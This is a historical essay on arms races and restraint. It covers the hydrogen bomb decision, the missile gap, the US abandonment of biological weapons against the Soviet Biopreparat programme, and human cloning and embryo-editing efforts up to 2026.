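York had directed the Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres for designing nuclear weapons. He later asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint and that the United States would continue to improve its fission bombs. In both his alternative histories, the Soviet Union tests Joe 4 in August 1953, and the United States detects the test and begins its own crash programme.

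In the "worst plausible" history, the Soviet Union still tests its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the American programme takes as long as the real one did after Truman's decision, it tests an equivalent of Mike in April 1956. York thinks it might have succeeded as early as September 1955, because by 1953 scientists would have had better computers, results from the boosting tests and three more years of theoretical work. The United States would then have been between two months ahead of the Soviet Union and five months behind it.

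York considers such a small difference unimportant, because turning a successful test into a large stockpile usually takes several years, and the United States had more production capacity. It would also have had many atomic bombs, including 500-kiloton bombs, each about as powerful as Joe 4 or more so.

York thinks that without Mike, the Soviet Union would most likely not have tested a true hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, years later than it did. Mike showed Soviet scientists that a much better design than Joe 4 was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. Without those advantages, the Soviet Union would probably have tested its bomb after the United States, even if the American program had started later.

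York also sees a possible benefit in a delay. It might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, and he thinks they were more interested in limiting weapons than Truman and Stalin had been. He puts their chance of reaching an agreement at much less than even, but thinks one would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later became a leading dissident, was much less hopeful about restraint. He argued in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. He thought they would have seen an American moratorium as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could.

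This is a serious objection to the hope that other countries would follow an American example, and to Fermi and Rabi's pledge if Stalin had signed it in bad faith. It weakens York's main argument much less, because that argument already assumes that the Soviet Union would carry on. York and Sakharov disagree mainly about what Stalin could have gained by exploiting a moratorium. York argues that Stalin could not have escaped retaliation by American atomic bombs. Stalin died in March 1953, before even the Joe 4 test, so his successors would have decided how to use any lead.

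York's argument is weaker on the political effects. A Soviet hydrogen bomb with no American equivalent might have frightened American allies or made Soviet leaders bolder, even if it gave them no usable military advantage. York also knew in hindsight how long each step had taken, but a cautious president in 1950 might have feared that Soviet scientists would find the right design first and keep their lead for years. Even so, York shows that the United States could realistically have waited for evidence of a Soviet thermonuclear test, because a test could have given several years' warning before the Soviet Union had many bombs.

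### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

American intelligence had already overestimated Soviet strength in the mid-1950s. Official estimates from 1954 to 1957 put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States expanded its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only about 30 M-4s, the jet bomber behind much of the alarm, and it built 93 in all. Counting its other heavy bombers, including propeller-driven aircraft, the CIA put the total at about 150 in 1961. The "bomber gap" exaggerated a Soviet force that was real but far smaller than the American one.

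Fear of a missile gap soon followed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union carried out its first successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study known as the Gaither report. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and recommended increasing the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600.

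This possibility was frightening because the United States depended on bombers to retaliate, and most of them were at known airfields that a missile could reach in about half an hour. If the Soviet Union had enough missiles to hit all the bases at once, it might attack without suffering much in return, or use the threat of an attack to force concessions. The size of the Soviet force mattered because a few missiles could destroy cities but could not prevent retaliation.

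Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, began working on this problem in 1958 at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls that the Air Force and CIA then expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live long enough to collect.

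The Soviet government encouraged these fears. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The American armed services also disagreed among themselves. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written in May, record the previous year's forecasts for the number of Soviet ICBMs that would be ready on launchers:

| Forecast made in 1960 by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
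|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs and bombers, had the highest forecast. Its analysts may have believed their numbers, but the Air Force had an interest in the result. By May 1961 the CIA had cut its own figure for the middle of that year to between 50 and 100.

Satellites provided better evidence. An American spy satellite first returned photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and later flights covered many of the places where analysts had suspected missile bases. Many of the places photographed had no bases. The sites that analysts did find resembled the launch pads at Soviet test ranges, which helped them recognise others. By September 1961, they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely.

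### How many missiles did the Soviet Union have?

As Ellsberg remembers it, the revised estimate of 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. He says the United States then had about 40, a lead of ten to one. His account is now a standard version of the story, and Belfield relies on it.

On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers from which missiles could reach the United States. The State Department later published the declassified estimate with some passages removed. The low end allowed for the possibility that only "a few launchers" were ready, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, and the high end allowed for bases that satellites had missed. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed and thought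 there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

Four missiles would fit the low end, so Ellsberg may have been right about what the Soviet Union had. But the agencies did not claim to know that it had exactly four. If the United States had 40 ICBMs, the agencies' estimate gives it a lead of between 1.6 to one and four to one. Even without counting the American advantage in bombers, that contradicts the fear of a large Soviet lead.

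Belfield also dates the correction too early, to 7 June 1961, when the agencies issued the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). A memorandum from later that year, which the State Department has published, gives the June figure as 50 to 100 launchers and calls it "probably too high". The agencies did not sharply reduce their estimate until September.

The September estimate also complicates the idea that the Soviet Union had decided not to race. The agencies thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a small number of their first ICBM, which was powerful but cumbersome, while they developed a smaller one. The agencies believed that the Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred ICBMs and would probably have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within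 reach of American allies in Europe.

Ellsberg went further and concluded that the small number of ICBMs virtually destroyed the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted to conquer the world as Hitler had. The Soviet Union could have built many more in the only years when they might have disarmed the United States, but it had not tried. Given the agencies' explanation, the small number is weaker evidence about Soviet intentions, because a government with aggressive plans might also wait for a better missile. But it still shows that Soviet leaders did not feel an urgent need to be able to strike first.

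The new information did not stop the American build-up, which, like the atomic bomb project, outlasted the fear that had helped start it. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, General Thomas Power, the head of the bomber and missile force, wanted 10,000 Minutemen, the next American ICBM. The United States eventually built about a tenth as many, which was still far more than it needed to match the Soviet force of 1961.

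### Belfield's mistaken races

Belfield argues that the atomic and missile programmes were both mistaken races. He thinks the missile race may have brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That seems too long for the invention itself, since American engineers had attempted an ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success and five months before the Gaither report. Fear of a gap better explains how many missiles the United States built, and how quickly, than why it developed them.

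He draws three lessons from these cases. The first is to make sure there really is a race before joining it. The missile gap supports this, because better intelligence changed the American estimate roughly tenfold within about a year. But in 1957 the United States had no satellites to photograph Soviet bases, so officials had to make some decisions before they knew whether there was a race. They could still have chosen steps that would be useful either way, such as dispersing bombers to more airfields, while they waited for better evidence.

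Belfield's second lesson is to be wary of secrecy. Soviet secrecy was a major cause of the mistaken belief in a missile gap, because it let Khrushchev bluff about how many missiles he had. On the American side, he notes that officials classified the revised estimate above Top Secret, which kept most people from learning that the gap did not exist. But publicity was also risky. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Belfield thinks the speech humiliated him and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

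The hydrogen bomb shows how limited scientists' power can be, which qualifies the third lesson, that they have a lot of it and should not give it up easily. The government's own scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme, and Truman overruled them three months later. Other able scientists were willing to do the work. Oppenheimer continued to advise the government for a time, but lost his security clearance in 1954. Scientists may be able to slow a programme down if they agree with one another, but when they disagree, a government can choose which experts to use.

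Belfield chose his main cases because the fear behind them proved wrong, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. He partly acknowledges this by listing counterexamples, including correct intelligence about foreign battleships before the First World War. He also suggests more mistaken races, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists version of the argument adds that a mistaken sprint is not always dangerous. A fuller list would include the hydrogen bomb as a race in which the rival was making a serious effort.

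At other times, American officials underestimated the Soviet Union. At the end of the Second World War, most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb. It tested one four years and six weeks after the first American test. York writes that nearly everyone in government was nonetheless astonished, because they had forgotten the forecast or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. The Air Force had also dismissed reports in 1946 that the Soviet Union was copying the American B-29 bomber, until copies appeared at an air show near Moscow the following year.

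The missile estimates eventually proved too low as well. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of American intelligence on Soviet forces, records that analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, about 50 per cent more than the United States. The large American force of the 1960s was probably one reason for this build-up, although American intelligence agencies had already concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs.

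## Biological weapons: one side stops, the other expands

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later joined a treaty banning them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some people conclude that restraint fails because a rival will cheat in secret. Others reply that the United States lost nothing important by stopping.

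### Wartime fears

British officials had some reason to fear German germ warfare in the 1930s, because German agents had infected horses and mules with anthrax and glanders during the First World War. Soon after war broke out in 1939, Frederick Banting, the Canadian co-discoverer of insulin, urged Britain to prepare germ weapons so that it could retaliate in kind. The government set up a research group at Porton Down in southern England in 1940. Its scientists exploded anthrax bombs near tethered sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island, and made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, which aircraft could have scattered over German pastures.

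In 1941 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the danger of biological weapons. Its committee assumed that a country at war would use any weapon that seemed advantageous, and so inferred enemies' intentions from their capabilities. It advised the government to study both attack and defence. Roosevelt approved a programme in 1942, and the army opened its main laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, the next year.

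Germany was making no comparable effort. In May 1942, a few weeks before its leaders decided against a full-scale atomic project, Hitler forbade preparations for germ attacks and allowed only defensive work. Some officials went further than he permitted, but they produced no usable weapon. The Allies did not know how limited the German effort was, and before the Normandy landings they prepared more than a million doses of vaccine against botulinum toxin.

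Japan did have a serious programme, which began years before the British and American ones. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led it, argued that germ weapons must be effective, because otherwise countries would not have banned their use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. His organisation, best known as Unit 731, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941.

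So the Allies were racing mainly against the wrong enemy. They were slow to believe Chinese reports of the plague attacks, and American investigators concluded after the war that the United States had been well ahead of Japan in mass production and munitions. The United States then gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their results. It also continued its own programme, with the Soviet Union as the new rival.

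### Nixon's decision

The American weapons eventually worked. In the 1960s, tests in the Pacific showed that an aircraft could spray germs over a wide stretch of ocean and infect monkeys on boats there. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, which discusses a history of the programme by the science writer Ed Regis, notes that President Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had succeeded.

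By then chemical and biological weapons were unpopular. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of the whole subject. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes the memorandum of 28 May 1969 that began the review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological capability, while Laird's office and the president's science advisers favoured giving it up.

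The case against the weapons was partly military. Germs take days to make people ill, and their effects depend on wind, sunlight and the health of the target population, so a general could not count on them in battle. They could kill enormous numbers of civilians, but the United States could already do that with nuclear weapons, which were faster and more predictable. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, he would reply with nuclear weapons.

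Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was more concerned that the weapons would spread. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, but many could afford to grow anthrax. American research would show them how to use it and would make such weapons seem more acceptable. A country that already had nuclear weapons therefore had little to gain from developing another means of mass killing, and a lot to lose if poorer countries copied it. He was in effect denying the fourth premise of the race argument, that building the technology ourselves does not add to the danger.

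On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced the use of lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. None of this depended on the Soviet Union doing the same. If the weapons added little to American security even when the Soviet Union had them, there was no need to keep them to bargain with. According to Milton Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

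Bill Joy later took hope from this decision as an example of relinquishment. It meets the definition, since the weapons worked and the government gave them up deliberately. But the United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Britain also had nuclear weapons by the time it ended its own offensive biological programme in the 1950s.

### A treaty without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which Leitenberg says the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

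The convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins unless a peaceful use, such as protecting people from disease, justifies the kind and the amount. Whether the work is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. A country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb. An inspector who found the anthrax and the fermenters would still have to work out what they were for.

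The treaty provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this weakness because it had already decided to give up the weapons. A country violating the pledge on hydrogen bombs that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 would have needed test explosions, which other countries had a good chance of detecting. Tests of germ weapons are easier to hide because a country can run them on animals in a closed room or on a remote island.

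### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s it began a much larger effort. Leitenberg and the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas wrote a detailed history of it in 2012. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, says they used interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents. They describe Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the government created to run Ferment, a secret programme to genetically engineer disease-causing strains that had never existed in nature.

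The US House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), which contains testimony by Leitenberg, describes how scientists in the American programme before 1969 and the Soviet one before 1972 selected the hardiest and most virulent strains and tried to obtain some that resisted antibiotics. Genetic engineering offered a new and more direct way to give a germ these properties.

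Ken Alibek, the first deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. He estimated that the whole Soviet effort, including the military laboratories, had employed about 60,000 people at its peak, roughly half as many as the Manhattan Project. He also said that a single plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation, and that the Soviet Union had stockpiled smallpox. Outsiders cannot check all of his figures, but other former Soviet scientists and later visits to some of the sites support his general account.

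In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had argued for the American renunciation, examined the case in the 1980s and thought this explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city. They found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that sheep and cows had died farther along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994.

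American intelligence agencies had been suspicious for much longer. The US government formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in 1984, but it did not understand the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, drawing on a New Yorker article, reports that they found cleaned laboratories and sterilised production equipment, and heard flat denials.

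Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed. A month later he said the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was Communist Party chief there. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

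### Why did the Soviet Union expand?

Many Soviet scientists believed that the United States was cheating, so they were mistakenly racing against a programme that had ended. American intelligence may have helped cause the mistake. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a deception operation in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held.

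False stories about a hidden programme would do most damage if they reached Moscow after Nixon had announced that there was no programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes such stories from after 1969, and says that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write more cautiously that the deception "may have led" to a massive expansion of the anthrax work. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. This was far too little for a military programme, but a suspicious Soviet official could have taken it as a sign of something bigger.

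Fear of the United States was not the only motive. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin who rejected the science, and military money was a way to rebuild the field. The armed forces also had existing laboratories to protect. Soviet governments had invented some of the charges against the United States, and so had known for years that those charges were false. According to Leitenberg's testimony, this campaign of false accusations began in 1949. Its most famous claim was that American forces had used germ weapons in the Korean War.

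If fear had been the main motive, good evidence that the United States had stopped should have ended the Soviet programme. In December 1991 Alibek and other Soviet officials inspected American sites. He later wrote that the disused buildings convinced him there was no American programme, but that his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one. This suggests that at least some officials wanted to continue anyway. The Soviet Union broke up later that month, so nobody can know what it would have done next.

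The secrecy is also hard to explain if the programme was meant to deter an American attack, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. It makes more sense if Soviet commanders wanted the weapons for use in a major war.

### Accusations since 2025

The US State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) concludes that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, having "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It also finds North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It says that Iran still intends to research such weapons, but that nobody knows whether its leaders have ordered officials to keep the option open. The Washington Times (2025) reports that American officials are concerned about Chinese research on toxins with possible military uses.

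Arms Control Today (2005) reported much the same charge against Russia twenty years before this finding. The public evidence is mostly indirect, such as continuing renovation of a former Soviet virus weapons centre at Sergiyev Posad and Russia's failure to declare its military sites. Renovation alone proves little, since countries are allowed to have laboratories for defence. But Russia has never shown that it dismantled the Soviet programme, so its secrecy is more suspicious than similar secrecy would be from most countries.

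Russia has also accused Western countries. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that a Western network of more than 300 laboratories was violating the convention. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no documentary evidence. *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released material describing about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. The convention allows such research for peaceful purposes, so the laboratories' existence would not show a violation. In 2022 the United Nations said it had no information about any violation, and the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation.

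The convention now has 189 members but still no binding verification system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. More recently, President Trump proposed using AI to help enforce the convention. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) calls the proposal a significant milestone. Software might spot unusual purchases or gaps in a country's declarations, but it would be much less useful for finding out what happens inside a military laboratory closed to outsiders.

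### Did restraint fail?

The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a country can cheat on a large scale for many years without anyone proving it. It employed tens of thousands of people, and even a fatal accident in a major city did not provide conclusive proof. American restraint did not persuade the Soviet leadership to stop, but there is little reason to think that an American programme would have. The Soviet Union had been developing these weapons while the United States was too, and a real American programme would have given Soviet scientists a better argument for more money.

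The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with germs, and its programme, which American leaders barely knew about, led to no known American concession. A war might have changed this, since Alibek said that Soviet planners intended to put smallpox and plague on long-range missiles. But American anthrax would not have protected anyone from smallpox. Vaccines, drugs and early warning would have helped, and Nixon's decision allowed all of them. The United States probably lost more by not knowing the scale of the threat than by giving up its weapons, because officials did less to prepare than they might have.

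The stag hunt helps explain why the United States could be wrong about the Soviet Union without great danger. American nuclear weapons made a Soviet monopoly on germ weapons much less dangerous. In the game, if the payoff for refraining alone rises from 0 to 1, the same as when both sides build, building is never the better choice, even if the rival is certain to cheat.

This does not apply to a technology that gives its owner a large advantage and has no substitute. Suppose that being the only side to refrain would be a disaster worth −18. Building is then the better choice if the chance of a rival programme exceeds 5 per cent. After Biopreparat, it would be hard to put the chance of secret cheating that low without inspections. The exception, as before, is a technology that is as dangerous to its owners as to their enemies.

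How easily a rival could cheat also depends on the technology. Biopreparat could hide among ordinary medical and agricultural laboratories, whereas a programme that needed huge, distinctive factories would be easier to find. Meselson's worry about copying could apply even to a very powerful technology, if the leader's research made it cheap for others to follow. Inspections would also have helped the United States prove to Soviet officials that it had stopped, which it had no reliable way to do in the 1970s.

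## Human cloning, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Governments and scientists have also held back from biological technologies that nobody was developing as weapons. Nobody appears to have cloned a person, although the announcement of a cloned sheep in 1997 suggested that it might be possible. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos that became children, and a court later sent him to prison. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The race argument played only a small part in most of these cases. The main exception was medical research on cloned embryos, where many people argued that other countries would go ahead.

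### From a sheep to monkeys

A clone has the same genes as another animal. Nearly every cell in an animal contains a full set of genes in its nucleus, but a specialised cell, such as one in an udder, uses only some of them. As Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) explains, researchers had already cloned mammals from the cells of embryos. They had failed with cells from adults, and it was unclear whether the nucleus of an adult cell could still direct the development of a whole animal.

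Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, showed that it could. They worked at the Roslin Institute in Scotland, and their method had four steps:

1. They took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and made them stop dividing. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Report Cloning Adult Mammal* describes this as putting the cell to sleep, and calls it the secret of the method.
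2. They removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg of another breed of sheep.
3. They placed an udder cell beside the egg and applied electric pulses, which fused the two and started the egg developing.
4. They grew the embryo for several days and put it into a surrogate mother.

The team started with 434 eggs, according to Oxford University Press. It completed 277 transfers, but Vision's *Dolly* reports that only 29 of these became embryos. One became a lamb, Dolly, and DNA tests confirmed that she matched the ewe that supplied the udder cells.

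Monkeys were harder to clone. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai led by Qiang Sun announced two healthy cloned monkeys, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The team used a similar method, with extra treatments to help reset the nucleus, and took the nuclei from fetal cells. It also tried adult cells, with much worse results.

| Source of the nucleus | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
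| Adult sheep (announced 1997) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Monkey fetus (announced 2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Adult monkey (announced 2018) | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |

If doctors had tried to clone human adults with the same results, 42 women would have received embryos and no child would have survived for long. Mu-ming Poo, a senior member of the Shanghai team, said that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, had been overcome, but that the team had no intention of cloning people.

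### Bans on cloned babies, and unproven claims

Within days of the news about Dolly, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty against human cloning that binds the countries that ratify it, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime to put a cloned embryo into a woman. The United States never passed a national ban. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to prohibit all human cloning, including the creation of cloned embryos for research, but the Senate did not agree. Some states have their own bans, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over any attempt.

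Several people claimed to be going ahead despite the objections. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never provided DNA samples to prove this. The fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos also announced plans to clone babies, and Zavos later said he had transferred cloned embryos into women without producing a birth. A laboratory could easily verify a human clone by comparing the child's DNA with the donor's, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to have verified one.

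Zavos used a form of the race argument in 2001, when he said that cloning was already on its way, so responsible specialists should be the ones to develop it. Clonaid seemed to be the kind of irresponsible rival he had in mind, but it never showed that it could clone anyone. A government would have been mistaken to relax its rules so that respectable doctors could clone someone first.

### Would stem-cell research move abroad?

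The race argument had more influence on cloning research aimed at treatments. This research uses the same method as cloning a baby until the embryo is about five days old. Researchers then destroy the embryo to take its stem cells instead of putting it into a womb. Stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and scientists hoped to grow tissue that would match a patient. Supporters called this therapeutic cloning, and many of them wanted to ban cloning to produce babies.

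In August 2001 President Bush restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, and supporters of the research warned that scientists would leave for countries with looser rules. They had reason to worry, because Britain had legalised research on cloned embryos and Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist in California, moved to Cambridge that year.

South Korea then appeared to take the lead. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk, of Seoul National University, reported in a leading journal that he had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and American advocates cited his work as evidence that the United States was falling behind. In January 2006 a university investigation found that he had fabricated the results. Americans had been worrying about a lead that did not exist, much as they had with Khrushchev's missiles. Scientists in Oregon were the first to obtain such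 cells, and reported their results in 2013.

Hwang's work would not have been much of a threat even if it had been real. South Korea might have gained patents, jobs and prestige, but American patients could eventually have used the treatments too. The need for cloned embryos also shrank after 2006, when the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found how to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells.

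### The divided vote of 2005

The dispute over research also prevented a global treaty on cloned babies. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning alone. Hardly any government wanted to allow reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the ban to cover cloning for research as well. Neither side accepted the other's version, and after about four years of debate the General Assembly settled for a declaration.

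The UN General Assembly approved the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). That means 44 per cent of member states voted for it. The declaration is not binding. It asks countries to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity, and a government that approved of therapeutic cloning could interpret that wording as allowing the practice to continue. After an earlier committee vote, opponents had already said that such a divided result would have little political weight, as Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reports.

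Katja Grace is roughly right that countries abstain from cloning people without an explicit agreement not to. Many have national bans, and some European countries have a binding treaty, but there is no global one. Governments could probably have agreed on a global treaty against reproductive cloning if they had left research cloning out of it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a technique in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to cut a matching stretch of DNA. The cell often makes mistakes when it repairs the cut, and these can disable a gene. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* in their embryos, because many strains of HIV use the protein it makes to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third edited child was born later.

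The girls had little to gain from the editing, because doctors could already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and an edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells. Any mistake could also be passed on to the children's descendants.

International rivalry was one of He's motives. In an ethics statement written before the experiment, his team said it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive global effort to use gene editing. But no one else is known to have been close to a birth, and most of his rivals had decided to wait. In 2015 an international summit of scientists had called it irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

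This agreement did not stop him. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some tried to dissuade him, but none warned the public. After he announced the births, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

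The reaction is good evidence that governments did not want to race to produce edited children. American officials rushed to catch up with the Soviet Union after Sputnik, but no government announced a programme to match China's when the first edited children were born there, and China punished the man responsible. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but he did not get permission and is not known to have done it.

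### Companies that want to edit embryos

Most scientists still think it is too early to make children from edited embryos, and some think it may never be safe. But newer, more precise techniques have encouraged companies to try. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and prime editing can rewrite a short stretch.

About 100 people met in Berkeley, California, in June 2025 to discuss the future of human reproduction, as Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes. Some wanted to prevent disease, and some hoped for smarter and stronger children. Three companies with ambitions to edit embryos attracted attention that year:

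- Bootstrap Bio, in California, was raising money from investors. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) says that editing of the kind it was working on could remove inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits.
- Manhattan Genomics, in New York, was co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had first called it the Manhattan Project.
- Preventive, in San Francisco, has reportedly raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

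In November 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) noted that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had said which diseases it would target. Two of the three companies soon closed. A WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group critical of embryo editing, attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. They are not examples of restraint, because the founders had not changed their minds about the technology. Tie quickly started another company, Origin Genomics.

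Origin is testing its editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) includes an interview with a couple who gave the company three embryos. The wife has familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that can lead to colorectal cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. On average, half of such a couple's embryos will not have the mutation, so they can use IVF and choose an unaffected one. After several rounds of treatment, this couple had only one unaffected embryo, and they lost the pregnancy. Editing could help people like them, but there are far fewer of them than the hundreds of millions of people with genetic diseases whom Tie mentions.

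The companies mostly justify their work by the suffering it could prevent. Tie told NPR that if the technology proved safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. Lucas Harrington, Preventive's founder, argues that treating a sick adult usually cannot reverse the damage already done (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). Neither argument depends on competition from a foreign rival. Critics doubt that preventing disease is the companies' only aim. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, thinks their real business is improving babies, which Tie denies.

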